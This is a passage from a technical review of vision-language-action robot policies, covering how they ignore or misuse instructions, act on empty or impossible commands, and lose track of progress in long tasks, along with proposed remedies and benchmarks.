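Hou and Zhao also tested π0, SmolVLA and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action codes. The three models scored between 2.7% and 8.6% on the new tasks and between 38% and 48% on the standard ones. Hou and Zhao suggest that the design of π0-FAST makes it rely more on visual patterns, but given the low scores on the standard tasks, much of the three models' difficulty could come from poor motor control.

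The results for replaced objects in LIBERO-Object also differ between studies. π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of runs in Fang and colleagues' version, 11.5% in Jiang and colleagues' and 37.7% in Hou and Zhao's. The three teams tested different selections of tasks, and Hou and Zhao's scores for individual object changes ranged from 0% to 80%, so the selection alone could account for much of the spread. The direction of the effect is well established, but none of these percentages should be treated as the model's general success rate with replaced objects.

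### Words that affect the movement without choosing the task

The policies in these tests do respond to language. Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instruction and measured success on the original task. In one condition they replaced nouns with random ones, such as "umbrella", and in the other they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence built from random words. The table gives success rates in percent.

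| Policy | Object: original | Object: random nouns | Object: random sentence | Goal: original | Goal: random nouns | Goal: random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 75.2 | 4.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 61.4 | 12.0 |

On LIBERO-Goal, random sentences brought all four policies close to the 10% success rate possible without the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, a policy can still infer the task from the scene, yet three of the four lost a third or more of their successes. An unfamiliar sentence evidently disrupts the movement even when the policy doesn't need the sentence to choose a target.

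The random-noun results are less informative than they look because the software replaced only words on a list of 45 object names. The list lacks "soup", "milk", "ketchup", "juice" and "dressing", so in half of the LIBERO-Object tasks the target's name stayed and only the word "basket" was replaced. "Stove" is missing too, so "turn on the stove" was unchanged. π0.5 may have scored 81.5% on LIBERO-Goal because the remaining words were enough to distinguish ten familiar instructions.

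A policy can also obey a word completely without knowing what it refers to. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces BeTTER, a set of simulated tests that recombine what a policy has already learned. In the coffee-making test, the robot must grasp one of two objects, which the instruction identifies by either position ("top" or "bottom") or colour ("red" or "blue"). During training, "red" went with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was on top. The policies had already seen all the objects and locations, so the test required no new movement. Guessing would pick the correct object 50% of the time.

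| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T N1.6's score of 5% is more informative than 50% would have been, because a policy that is wrong so consistently must be responding to the word "red". It had apparently learned "red" as an instruction to move down, and it moved down to the blue object. Being-H0.5, another VLA model, tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction was, which explains its high scores for "top" and "red".

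π0.5 was close to guessing and often stopped early. The paper suggests that the word called for a downward movement and the image for an upward one, so that the two cancelled out and the arm stalled. It offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it.

If the experimenters had left the objects in their training positions and only switched between "red" and "blue", GR00T N1.6 would probably have appeared to follow the instructions. Changing the word in a fixed layout shows that the word determines which movement the robot makes, but an experimenter also has to move the object to find out whether the model connects the word to it.

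### When policies do follow a changed instruction

When Xie and Alanwar swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal, the policy followed the new one 97% of the time, seemingly the opposite of the LIBERO-Object result. The difference comes mostly from the training data. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks demonstrated in one scene, which gives it an information bound of 3.3 bits, compared with zero for LIBERO-Object, so a policy that ignored the instructions would have a higher training loss.

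π0.5 shows the contrast within a single model. In the table, a "new" instruction is one that had no demonstrations in that scene.

| Tasks demonstrated in the scene | Instruction in the test | Success at the requested task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (LIBERO-Object) | Demonstrated | 98.2% | Jiang and colleagues |
| One (LIBERO-Object) | New | 11.5% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Ten (LIBERO-Goal) | Demonstrated | 97.0% | Hou and Zhao |
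| Ten (LIBERO-Goal) | New | 30.0% | Hou and Zhao |

The last row limits what we can conclude from high scores on LIBERO-Goal. The policy has to use language there, but it only has to distinguish ten sentences, and it could do so by attaching one movement to each. When Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on nine new instructions for the same scene, changing the object or the destination, success fell from 97% to 30%. Since 30% is still well above zero, π0.5 had learned something that carried over to new sentences, but much less than its score on the ten familiar ones suggests.

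The same holds for real robots. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes with 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two others. If the demonstrations are about equally long, the instruction adds about 0.53 bits of information about the task once the scene is known. In one scene, three identical white cups stood in a row, and the middle one was the usual target. The robot touched the correct cup in 20% of trials when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one. It also mixed up cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and need the same grasp.

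### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

*LangForce* proposes to change what training rewards. It begins with Bayes' rule for a policy π:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) · p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v).

Here p(a | v) is the image-only policy, which describes what a robot would usually do in this scene. Dividing by it and taking logarithms gives

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

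The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. If soup and ketchup are equally likely and the arm moves toward the ketchup, the probability of the ketchup instruction rises from one half to nearly 1, so the right-hand side is almost 1 bit. For an action that would suit either instruction, it is 0. Its average is I(a; ℓ | v), the information from the bound.

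To estimate both sides with one network, the team adds 64 learned tokens that collect information for the action expert. The backbone reads its input in order, and each token can draw only on what came before it. With the new tokens between the image and the instruction, they carry only visual information. With the tokens after the instruction, they carry both. Training runs both arrangements, and the robot uses only the second, so the method adds no delay at run time. The loss that training minimises is

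0.7 · (error with instruction) + 0.3 · (error from image only) − 0.1 · (reward for revealing the instruction).

Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal. On SimplerEnv, the extra tokens alone raised success to 57.5%, and the method without the reward term reached 61.3%.

The derivation doesn't fully explain these gains. If a scene has only ever appeared with one instruction, p(ℓ | v) is already 1 and no action can get any reward, so the objective is still subject to the bound that motivates it. The implementation also departs from the formula. For the reward term, the network predicts the instruction from the image and from tokens computed from the image alone, which in principle add no information about the instruction. The term improved the scores, but perhaps for a different reason from the one the paper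 gives.

*LangForce* also reports that its network predicted the instruction from the image less accurately than the baseline on LIBERO-Goal, and takes this as a sign that the network preserved the proper uncertainty. The average error was 9.47 nats per token, against 8.51 for the baseline (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But an even guess among ten equally likely instructions would have an error of only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both networks therefore predicted the text very badly, and a higher error doesn't by itself show that *LangForce*'s network captured which instructions the image leaves open.

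An image-only policy could come close to the RoboCasa score, so the gain there is weak evidence about language. A test with real vegetables is more convincing. The team recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, and the number of successes in 120 trials rose from 71 to 97. A policy that ignored the instruction should succeed in about a quarter of the trials. The baseline was already far above that, probably because its training data covered all four vegetables in one scene. The test didn't require either policy to fetch an object it hadn't been trained to fetch in that scene.

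### Learning to act first and to listen second

Xu and colleagues' BayesVLA uses the same rule but splits training into two stages. First, a network learns from images alone which movements are possible. Its weights then stay fixed while a second, smaller part learns which of those movements suit the instruction. For grasping, an existing model proposes many ways to pick up the objects on the table, and the second part scores each one against the instruction. For the movement after the grasp, the second part consists of extra layers that adjust the trajectory.

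BayesVLA's first stage is meant to learn whatever the image can teach about the action, so that only the instruction can reduce the error further. This works only if the instruction adds information to the image. In LIBERO-Object it adds practically none, with a conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) of 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the results reflect this. When the requested task changed under the LIBERO-PRO protocol, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of runs, against 1% for π0.5 and 0% for π0 and OpenVLA. A model could average 10% over ten tasks by solving one of them every time. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the limited variety of instructions in the training data.

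Xu and colleagues tested BayesVLA on their own pick-and-place benchmark, where the software draws the instruction at random for each scene. With familiar objects, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of runs, π0.5 in 48% and π0 in 26%. With four objects on the table, no policy could reach 84% without using the instruction. However, much of BayesVLA's lead over π0.5 may come from its specialised grasping model, since Xu and colleagues observed that π0.5 usually interpreted the instruction correctly and then misaligned its grasp. π0 more often chose the wrong object.

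### Amplifying the difference that the instruction makes

Fang and colleagues leave the policy as it is and correct its output. At each call they compute two action chunks, one with the instruction and one without, and combine them as

a = a₀ + ω · (a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the prediction from the image only, a₁ is the prediction with the instruction and ω is a number they choose. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. A larger value exaggerates whatever difference the instruction made.

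Suppose the image alone would move the gripper 10 millimetres to the left, towards the soup, and adding "ketchup" reduces this to 8. The instruction has contributed 2 millimetres to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value Fang and colleagues use for π0.5, the gripper moves 7 millimetres to the left, and with ω = 3, their value for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 4. In both cases it still moves towards the soup, and the policy then repeats the calculation from the new position. If the instruction makes no difference, there is nothing to amplify. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

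The image-only prediction can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a second network trained without language. The second network worked better. On LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's contact with the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success from 13.2% to 21.7%. Completions of the old task fell much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so more runs completed neither task. Near people or fragile objects, leaving the wrong task unfinished may be preferable to completing it. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

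A policy that relies on the shortcut fails this test, because carrying out the usual task counts against it. On real robots, the method increased contact with the requested object by an average of 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2 points. Computing an action chunk took about 133 milliseconds instead of 80, and the second network nearly doubled the memory needed.

Fang and colleagues also tried randomly dropping the text during training, a common technique in image generation that teaches one network to work with and without text. This made π0.5 worse. On tasks where the requested object had previously been a background object, contact with it fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. Training on examples without instructions presumably gave the policy more practice at acting from the image alone.

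### Demonstrating several tasks in one scene

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the scene alone doesn't determine the task, which *LangForce* recommends as the long-term solution. Hou and Zhao tried this by training π0.5 on scripted demonstrations of their new tasks. Training on a single new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%. Hou and Zhao call this memorisation, since a policy could achieve it by learning to perform the new task in that scene instead of the old one, without using the instruction.

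Training on a mixture of tasks is a better test of whether the instruction decides the task. After training on five new tasks and one standard task, π0.5 succeeded at the new ones in 28% of runs, up from 0%. When Hou and Zhao added the rest of the 40 standard tasks to the training data, success on the new tasks fell to 4%. The new tasks were a small part of the larger mixture, and most of the other data again came from scenes with one task each.

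A third attempt, with 16 new tasks and no standard ones, reduced success on those same tasks from 26.2% to 6.2%. Hou and Zhao see a fundamental limit in how current models learn varied instructions. Their experiments may not support so broad a conclusion, because they trained on one consumer graphics card and used LoRA, a method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

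Fang and colleagues got better results with far fewer demonstrations, but on a smaller problem. They kept 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each real scene and varied the number for the alternative tasks. The table shows combined results for four alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with amplified instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
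| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than amplification alone, and the two remedies worked well together. The policies had to distinguish only three instructions per scene, and the alternatives were no longer entirely new to them. But Fang and colleagues moved the objects between trials, so one fixed movement per instruction would probably not have been enough.

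## What policies do when no task is given or the task is impossible

A robot may get no usable request because speech recognition drops a sentence, a microphone picks up a nearby conversation, or someone asks for an object that isn't in the room. In most of these cases the robot should stay still, and Jang and colleagues tested whether VLA policies do.

### Changing only the instruction

The tests took place in LIBERO-Goal's single kitchen. The team ran every policy from the same 200 starting states, 20 from each of the ten tasks, with the same random seeds, and changed only the instruction. After each step, the software checked the goal conditions of all ten tasks, whichever task the starting state came from.

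They tested six checkpoints, which are saved versions of trained networks: π0.5, SmolVLA, Fast-WAM, Evo-1 and two versions of GR00T N1.7. Evo-1 is a small VLA model with a backbone of about 1 billion parameters. One GR00T version was NVIDIA's official checkpoint for LIBERO-Goal, and the team fine-tuned the other on 200 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations.

Every run falls into one of four categories:

- **Completion:** the goal condition of any of the ten tasks becomes true.
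- **Attempt:** the robot completes nothing, but its gripper touches an object or a fixture such as the stove.
- **Motion without contact:** the robot completes and touches nothing, but its arm moves 5 centimetres or more.
- **Non-start:** none of the above.

An ordinary evaluation checks only the task that belongs to the starting state, so when the instruction is empty, it can miss that the policy completed a different task. A policy that always put the bowl on the plate would score 10%, the most a policy that ignores language can score on this suite, and would seem to do very little without instructions. π0.5 came close to this. With an empty instruction, it scored 9.0% on the ordinary measure but completed one of the ten tasks in 94.0% of runs.

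The table gives success with the original instructions, followed by how often each policy completed any task when nobody had specified one.

| Policy | Original instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" | Most frequent task when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7 (team's version) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% | Wine bottle on rack |
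| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7 (official) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% | Bowl on top of cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | Turn on stove (5 runs) |

The robot arm started moving in every one of these runs without a task. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks, but with an empty instruction its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. With "do something" it touched nothing in 153 runs, though the arm typically travelled 42 centimetres in those runs. SmolVLA was also the weakest policy on ordinary instructions, so its runs with an empty instruction may have been failed attempts to turn on the stove.

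Each policy had one or two default tasks, and its most frequent task was usually the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". All six policies were in the same kitchen, so the default must depend on the network and its training as well as on the scene. The default is a tendency rather than a fixed response. When the team reran the GR00T checkpoints with different random noise, the same starting state led to the same outcome only 47–65% of the time.

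The two GR00T checkpoints also completed other kitchen tasks when instructed to, in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs, so they were using the words. They then received six impossible requests, including "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint stayed still in any of the 400 runs, and they completed one of the ten kitchen tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of runs. When a request named something absent, such as a banana or a television, the team's GR00T completed a task in 63.5% of runs.

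Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects the task but doesn't control whether the robot starts. The evidence about starting covers all six checkpoints, but the evidence about selecting comes only from the two GR00T versions, which share an architecture.

### How training leads to a default task

The demonstrations never show a robot staying still on purpose, so minimizing the training error doesn't teach the policy the right output for an empty string. The team's GR00T learned from only ten different sentences. It must still produce an action chunk at every call, and every chunk it learned from moves the arm towards completing a task.

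GR00T generates movements by refining random noise. Without a familiar instruction to narrow the options, the result may be any movement that suits the picture, which would explain why different noise can lead the robot to perform a different task. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

Once the arm is moving, the camera images probably keep it going. When the gripper is beside the bowl, the image resembles the middle of a bowl demonstration, where the next movement is a grasp. Jang and colleagues compared the action chunks that their GR00T model produced from the same image under different instructions. Random noise could account for the difference in 11.1% of pairs at the start of a run and in 94.6% by step 75.

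*DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change partway through a run, found a similar effect. A policy fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still" often failed to stop when it was switched to that instruction in the middle of a task. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to continue the grasp.

### Telling the policy not to move

The simplest remedy Jang and colleagues tried was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. None of the six checkpoints produced a non-start with this addition, and three completed more unrequested tasks than they had without it.

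The sentence also lowered success rates when the task was valid. SmolVLA's success on the original instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%, Fast-WAM's from 95.5% to 82.0% and Evo-1's from 92.0% to 80.0%. In most checkpoints, the sentence changed which default task the robot carried out, so the networks seem to have treated it as part of the task description. The team tried only one wording, but ordinary VLA training doesn't teach a network to treat part of its instruction as a condition on the rest.

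### Comparing the instruction with an empty one

Another remedy leaves the policy alone and checks its first output. At the start of a run, the software asks for two action chunks from the same image and the same random noise, one for the given instruction ℓ and one for an empty string ∅. It then computes the distance

d = (1/H) · Σₜ ‖(aₜ(ℓ) − aₜ(∅)) / σ‖,

where H is the number of movements in the chunk and dividing by σ puts the action's dimensions on a common scale. If d is above a threshold τ, the run goes ahead. Otherwise the software holds the arm still for the whole run. This check is called a gate.

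To set τ, the team took 50 starting states and, for each one, gave each policy the same image and instruction ten times with different random noise. They then measured the distance between every pair of the ten resulting chunks. This gave 2,250 distances, and τ is the value that 95% of them fall below. A distance above τ suggests that the instruction has changed the movement by more than noise usually does.

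For the team's GR00T, the threshold τ was 1.179. The median distance was below τ for "do something" (0.227), so the gate stopped the robot, and above τ for an original instruction (2.670), so the gate let the robot act. In 200 runs with each instruction, the gate stopped the robot 199 times for "do something" and 197 times for "xxx", and let it act 197 times for the original instruction. The gate worked about as well on four of the other checkpoints.

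The gate worked poorly on π0.5, where τ was 1.313. It blocked 22.0% of the original instructions, which cut success from 96.0% to 73.5%, and it let through 10.5% of the "do something" runs and 34.0% of the "xxx" runs. Most of the wrongly blocked instructions belonged to three tasks, including the one π0.5 does most often by default. The method is inherently prone to this kind of error. If π0.5 would put the bowl on the plate anyway, telling it to do so barely changes the first chunk, so the gate can mistake a valid instruction for a missing one.

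The gate therefore measures whether the instruction changes the first movement, not whether the task is possible. An impossible instruction such as "Eat the cream cheese" might well pass, but the team tested only original, empty, neutral and nonsense instructions. Checking later in the run wouldn't help, because by step 75 even valid instructions produce nearly identical action chunks.

### Adding examples of staying still

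If the missing examples cause the problem, adding some should help. Jang and colleagues repeated their GR00T fine-tuning three times with different random seeds, but in 15% of the training samples they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and set the target action to no movement. Everything else stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new examples.

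The three resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 runs where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". They touched nothing in at least 98% of these runs, and their success rates on the original instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. This is good evidence that the training data, rather than a limit of the architecture, produced the default tasks on such inputs.

Keeping the arm in place was less reliable. The inputs now also included new neutral sentences such as "the coffee is hot". Depending on the input, the non-start rate was 87.5–100% for one seed, 25.0–81.0% for another and 1.0–57.0% for the third. In most of the remaining runs, the arm drifted slowly. An average drift of 0.17 millimetres per step in one direction crosses the 5-centimetre limit within the 300 steps of a full run. A controller that ignored very small commands might prevent much of this drift, but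 the team didn't try it.

The policies had a more serious weakness with requests for absent objects. All three started moving every time and completed a task in 66–70% of runs, about the same as without the new training examples. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but this doesn't help with "Open the refrigerator door" when there is no refrigerator. A policy can detect that problem only by comparing the sentence with the image, which the new examples never required.

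### Blocking movement until a command arrives

A company deploying a robot could avoid much of this by disabling the motors until a command comes in. Such an interlock needs no training and no threshold. If an operator types or confirms every command, the robot never acts on an empty instruction.

The interlock blocks empty commands but not meaningless ones. Jang and colleagues calculated its effect from their existing runs. For π0.5, it would have prevented the 188 tasks that the robot completed with an empty instruction, but allowed the 180 it completed with "do something" and the 173 with "xxx". It would also allow an overheard sentence or a request for a banana that isn't there. The interlock checks only once, when the command arrives, and the policy then acts for the rest of the run without another check.

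The arrangement's safety therefore depends on whoever or whatever sends the commands. That may be acceptable when a person types and confirms the instruction, but it is harder to justify when the commands come from speech recognition or from another AI model that can misjudge the scene.

### Stopping a task that has already begun

A policy that has learned not to start a task may still finish it once another policy has started it. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT in several ways to avoid particular LIBERO tasks. They let the original policy begin a forbidden task and then handed control to the retrained one. Some of the retrained policies never turned on the stove when they controlled the whole run, but turned it on in every run they took over halfway.

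Stopping can also cause damage. Some policies left a bottle-placing task unfinished by dropping the bottle. The team's own method, SAFI, replaces every action in demonstrations of the forbidden task with one that keeps the arm still and the gripper as it is, so a robot holding a bottle learns to keep holding it. Jang and colleagues' gate opens the gripper when it holds the arm still, which is harmless at the start of a run but would make the robot drop anything it was carrying.

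After a takeover, the original policy completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs, and a physical incident such as a dropped object occurred in 12.1%. With SAFI, the figures were 1.3% and zero. The training also had to include the original actions for permitted tasks. Without them, success on those tasks fell to zero in both suites where the team tested this, compared with 96.9% and 93.1% for the full method.

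The comparison with Jang and colleagues' fine-tuning suggests that examples of stopping need to cover the middle of a task, where the image itself prompts the next movement. But SAFI teaches a policy to hold still only for tasks that a developer has chosen in advance and for which demonstrations exist. It doesn't teach a general response to "stop", so it offers little help with an impossible request that nobody foresaw.

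### Contradictory instructions

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents ICBench, a benchmark that slightly changes the instructions of 30 LIBERO tasks so that they no longer fit the scene. The changed instructions may name a white bowl when the only bowl is black, give the destination a false colour, do both, or tell the robot to put something under the cabinet instead of on it. The team ran π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT 50 times on each version and counted how often the policies completed the original task.

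They did so in at least 90% of runs in 31 of the 36 combinations of policy, task suite and contradiction. On LIBERO-Goal, where the policy has to use the instruction, π0.5 fell only from 97.6% to between 90.4% and 94.2%. π0 had the largest drop, from 95.8% to 76.4% on the same suite, when the preposition was wrong.

Not all of these completions are clear mistakes. A person asked for the white bowl might reasonably hand over the only bowl on the table, even if it isn't white. It is harder to defend putting a bottle on the cabinet when the instruction was to put it under the cabinet.

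The team's remedy changes the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the result. A few words or markers can receive a large share of this attention. The method takes 40% of the attention those words or markers receive in the instruction and spreads it over the other words. On LIBERO-Goal with a wrong preposition, OpenVLA-OFT's completions fell from 90.2% to 58.4%, while π0.5's rose from 93.6% to 96.2%. π0 had the largest fall, to 36.4%, but it used a different version of the method. Success with valid instructions barely changed on average.

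### Failing is not refusing

A lower completion rate doesn't show that a policy has declined the task. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) examines what happens in the failed runs. The benchmark has 1,413 LIBERO instructions that contradict themselves, name missing objects, assume a false spatial relation or ask for something physically impossible. Each is given with and without an added prompt to check the premises first, for a total of 2,826 conflict tasks.

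Each conflicting run is paired with a run of the same policy from the same starting state with the valid instruction. The team measured how far the gripper moved towards the original object in each run, then divided the conflicting run's distance by the valid run's. If the gripper moved 28 centimetres closer in the valid run and 21 in the conflicting one, the ratio is 75%. They also measured how much smaller the robot's movements were in the conflicting run. The last two columns cover only pairs in which the policy completed the valid task and failed the conflicting one.

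| Policy | Completed original goal, valid instruction | Completed original goal, conflicting instruction | Approach to original object in failed runs | Reduction in movement in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |

When OpenVLA failed, it still went more than two-thirds of the way towards the original object on average, although it seems the most cautious policy judged by completions alone. Hou and colleagues call this pattern failed persistence, and they found it in all eight policies they tested. A robot that declined the task would have had an approach ratio near zero and a reduction in movement near 100%. Individual runs varied widely, so some failures may have been closer to real disengagement.

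Some conflicts hardly affected the outcome. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 completed the original goal in 93.8% of runs, versus 95.0% with the valid instruction. The prompt to check premises didn't help consistently, much like Jang and colleagues' prefix. With π0-FAST, it lowered completions under conflict by 20.8 percentage points, but it also lowered success on valid tasks by 38.8 points, so it mostly made the policy worse overall.

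### Training a policy to answer back

A policy can also learn to reply in words before it moves. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called IVA on simulated tasks with true and false instructions. Some false instructions were plausible, such as a request to close the blue safe when the scene contained a jar. The model should reply that it sees no safe and ask whether the person means the jar. Other false instructions were absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the model should refuse them and end the exchange.

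On nine tasks with 25 runs each, IVA detected all the plausible false instructions. It detected all the absurd ones in seven tasks and 80% of them in the other two. LLARVA, the model IVA was built on, detected none, which is unsurprising because its training gave it no way to reject an instruction. IVA succeeded on 42.7% of valid instructions and LLARVA on 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

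IVA was much better at detecting false instructions than at carrying out tasks. In the jar-closing task, for example, it never closed the jar but detected every false instruction. The test may be easier than it looks, because a model can reject "open the top elephant" without looking at the scene. A stricter test would give the same instruction in two scenes, with the object present in only one.

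*RationalVLA* (2025) also tests a system in which a separate vision-language model screens out defective instructions before they reach the action policy. As the paper points out, this doesn't improve the policy's own understanding of language.

A robot that can decline a task may do so too soon. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation agent looks for objects that may not exist, and it must explore before concluding that one is missing. Simply adding a "not found" action could make the agent give up early. A robot arm would have the same problem if the soup it was asked for were behind a cupboard door.

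### What remains untested on real robots

Jang and colleagues' results come from a single kitchen layout, and nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. The exception is a test by Zhang and colleagues, who asked a real arm running π0 to put a blue cube in an open drawer. When the instruction contradicted the scene, the arm frequently completed the task anyway. With Zhang and colleagues' attention remedy, it hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. They call this safe behaviour, but by Jang and colleagues' definition, a hovering arm counts as having started unless it stays within 5 centimetres of where it began. Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of trials.

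None of these studies measures how often a physical robot stays still when its instruction is empty, garbled or overheard from a conversation. They also don't test the gate or the hold-still training on hardware, where camera noise could shift the gate's threshold and a slow drift of a few centimetres could matter if someone's hand were nearby. Jang and colleagues included no hazardous tasks and didn't measure harm, so their completion rates measure how often a robot does something nobody asked for, but not how dangerous that would be.

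## Why policies lose their place in a long task

Even with a valid instruction, a policy has to track its progress through the task, and many VLA models can infer that progress only from the current images and joint readings. If two stages look the same but require different movements, such a policy can't determine which movement is right, a problem called task-state aliasing.

### One picture, two correct movements

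*TASKANCHOR* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot that must take a red block from one of two identical slots, set it on a blue pad and later return it to the slot it came from. The robot holds the block above the pad in the same pose just before placing it and just after picking it up again, and both times the pad and the slots are empty. It should lower the block the first time and carry it back to its slot the second time.

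A policy that depends only on its current inputs must respond to both moments with the same movement, or with the same probabilities if its output is partly random. Suppose it lowers the block with probability p. Then

P(right both times) = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)² ≤ 1/4.

A policy that always lowers the block never leaves the pad, and one that never lowers it takes the block back without placing it, so both fail every time. A policy does best by choosing between the two actions at random with p = 1/2, which succeeds in 25% of runs. It must then pick a slot. If the block started in each slot equally often, any way of choosing is right half the time, so the highest possible success rate falls to 12.5%.

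A larger network or more demonstrations can't raise this limit, because the input lacks the necessary information. A model that generates movements from random noise, as π0.5 does, can learn to produce each movement about half the time. A network trained on squared error would do worse, because it would learn to output the average of two conflicting demonstrations, which neither lowers the block properly nor carries it away.

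Aliasing also makes it hard for a policy to wait for an event. In a test on a real robot, a person lifted one of three objects and put it back, and the robot then had to pick up the matching object from another row. The table looks the same before and after the person's action, so a policy without memory can't tell whether to keep waiting. X-VLA failed all 25 trials that Liu and colleagues ran, sometimes because it started too early. If it had waited correctly and then guessed, it would have chosen the right object about eight times.

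### What can break the tie

The 25% ceiling assumes that the inputs are identical, that the policy makes one independent decision at each moment, and that it can't recover from a wrong one. Real inputs are rarely identical. The block may sit slightly differently in the gripper after the second grasp, or the arm may reach the same point with its joints at different angles. A network can learn to use these differences, although they may not be reliable from one run to the next.

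The robot's position can also serve as a memory. If a light marks the correct cup and then goes out, a policy that moved the arm above that cup while the light was on doesn't need to remember which cup it was. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) mention such strategies in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* as a way around a missing cue. In some tasks, their benchmark freezes the robot while showing the cue.

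Long action chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. If one chunk covers lowering the block, releasing it, grasping it again and carrying it away, the policy doesn't have to choose again at the second ambiguous moment. If the policy must instead make two independent decisions at each ambiguous moment and get all four right, its maximum success rate drops from 1/4 to 1/16.

*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by an engineering student who entered the BEHAVIOR challenge, describes a robot that at first replanned at every step and averaged its recent predictions. Halfway through a doorway, it might act as if the door were still closed, try to open it and collide with it. When the team had the robot execute chunks of 50 actions before looking again, its success rate at navigation rose from about 30% to 100%.

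The student thinks the change helped because the policy had no record of what it had been doing. But the change also removed the averaging, which may have blended conflicting plans into a movement that suited neither. The team's overall challenge score was only 1.78%, so the robot was still poor at whole tasks even when it committed to longer chunks.

### What the memory benchmarks measure

A long task doesn't necessarily require memory. LIBERO-Long, for example, keeps all the relevant information in view, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RMBench*. They define a task's memory complexity as the smallest number of past observations, k, that a policy needs in addition to the current observation and the goal to act optimally. Most standard benchmarks have k = 0. RMBench has five two-armed tasks with k = 1, such as returning a block to its starting place, and four with k ≥ 2,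 such as pressing a button a set number of times.

The definition can undercount if taken literally, because the choice of which old image to keep can carry information. For example, a rule could store the number of presses in one image by keeping an image of a raised arm after two presses and a lowered arm after three. In practice, Chen and colleagues list the points where the current image allows more than one action, find the past events that determine which one to take, and remove duplicates.

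Passing a task can require more than the correct final arrangement of objects. According to *Memory Without Curation* (2026), RMBench's Cover Blocks task requires a full sequence of covering and uncovering and rejects steps done out of order.

Liu and colleagues report that, without memory, π0.5 averaged 14% success and X-VLA 12% on the five tasks with k = 1. Both policies executed 30 actions between images, so long action chunks did not solve the problem. Poor motor control probably wasn't the main cause, since π0.5 reached 100% success on three of the five tasks once an added module gave it information about earlier steps.

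MIKASA-Robo-VLA covers more kinds of memory. It has 90 simulated tasks, and 80 of them hide a cue that the robot needs later, such as the colour of a cube or the order in which several cubes lit up. In 28 tasks, the cue typically disappears more than 16 steps (1.6 seconds) before the stage where the robot must use it. Sixteen images is the longest fixed history among the VLA models that Cherepanov and colleagues surveyed, so adding a few recent frames to the input would often not be enough.

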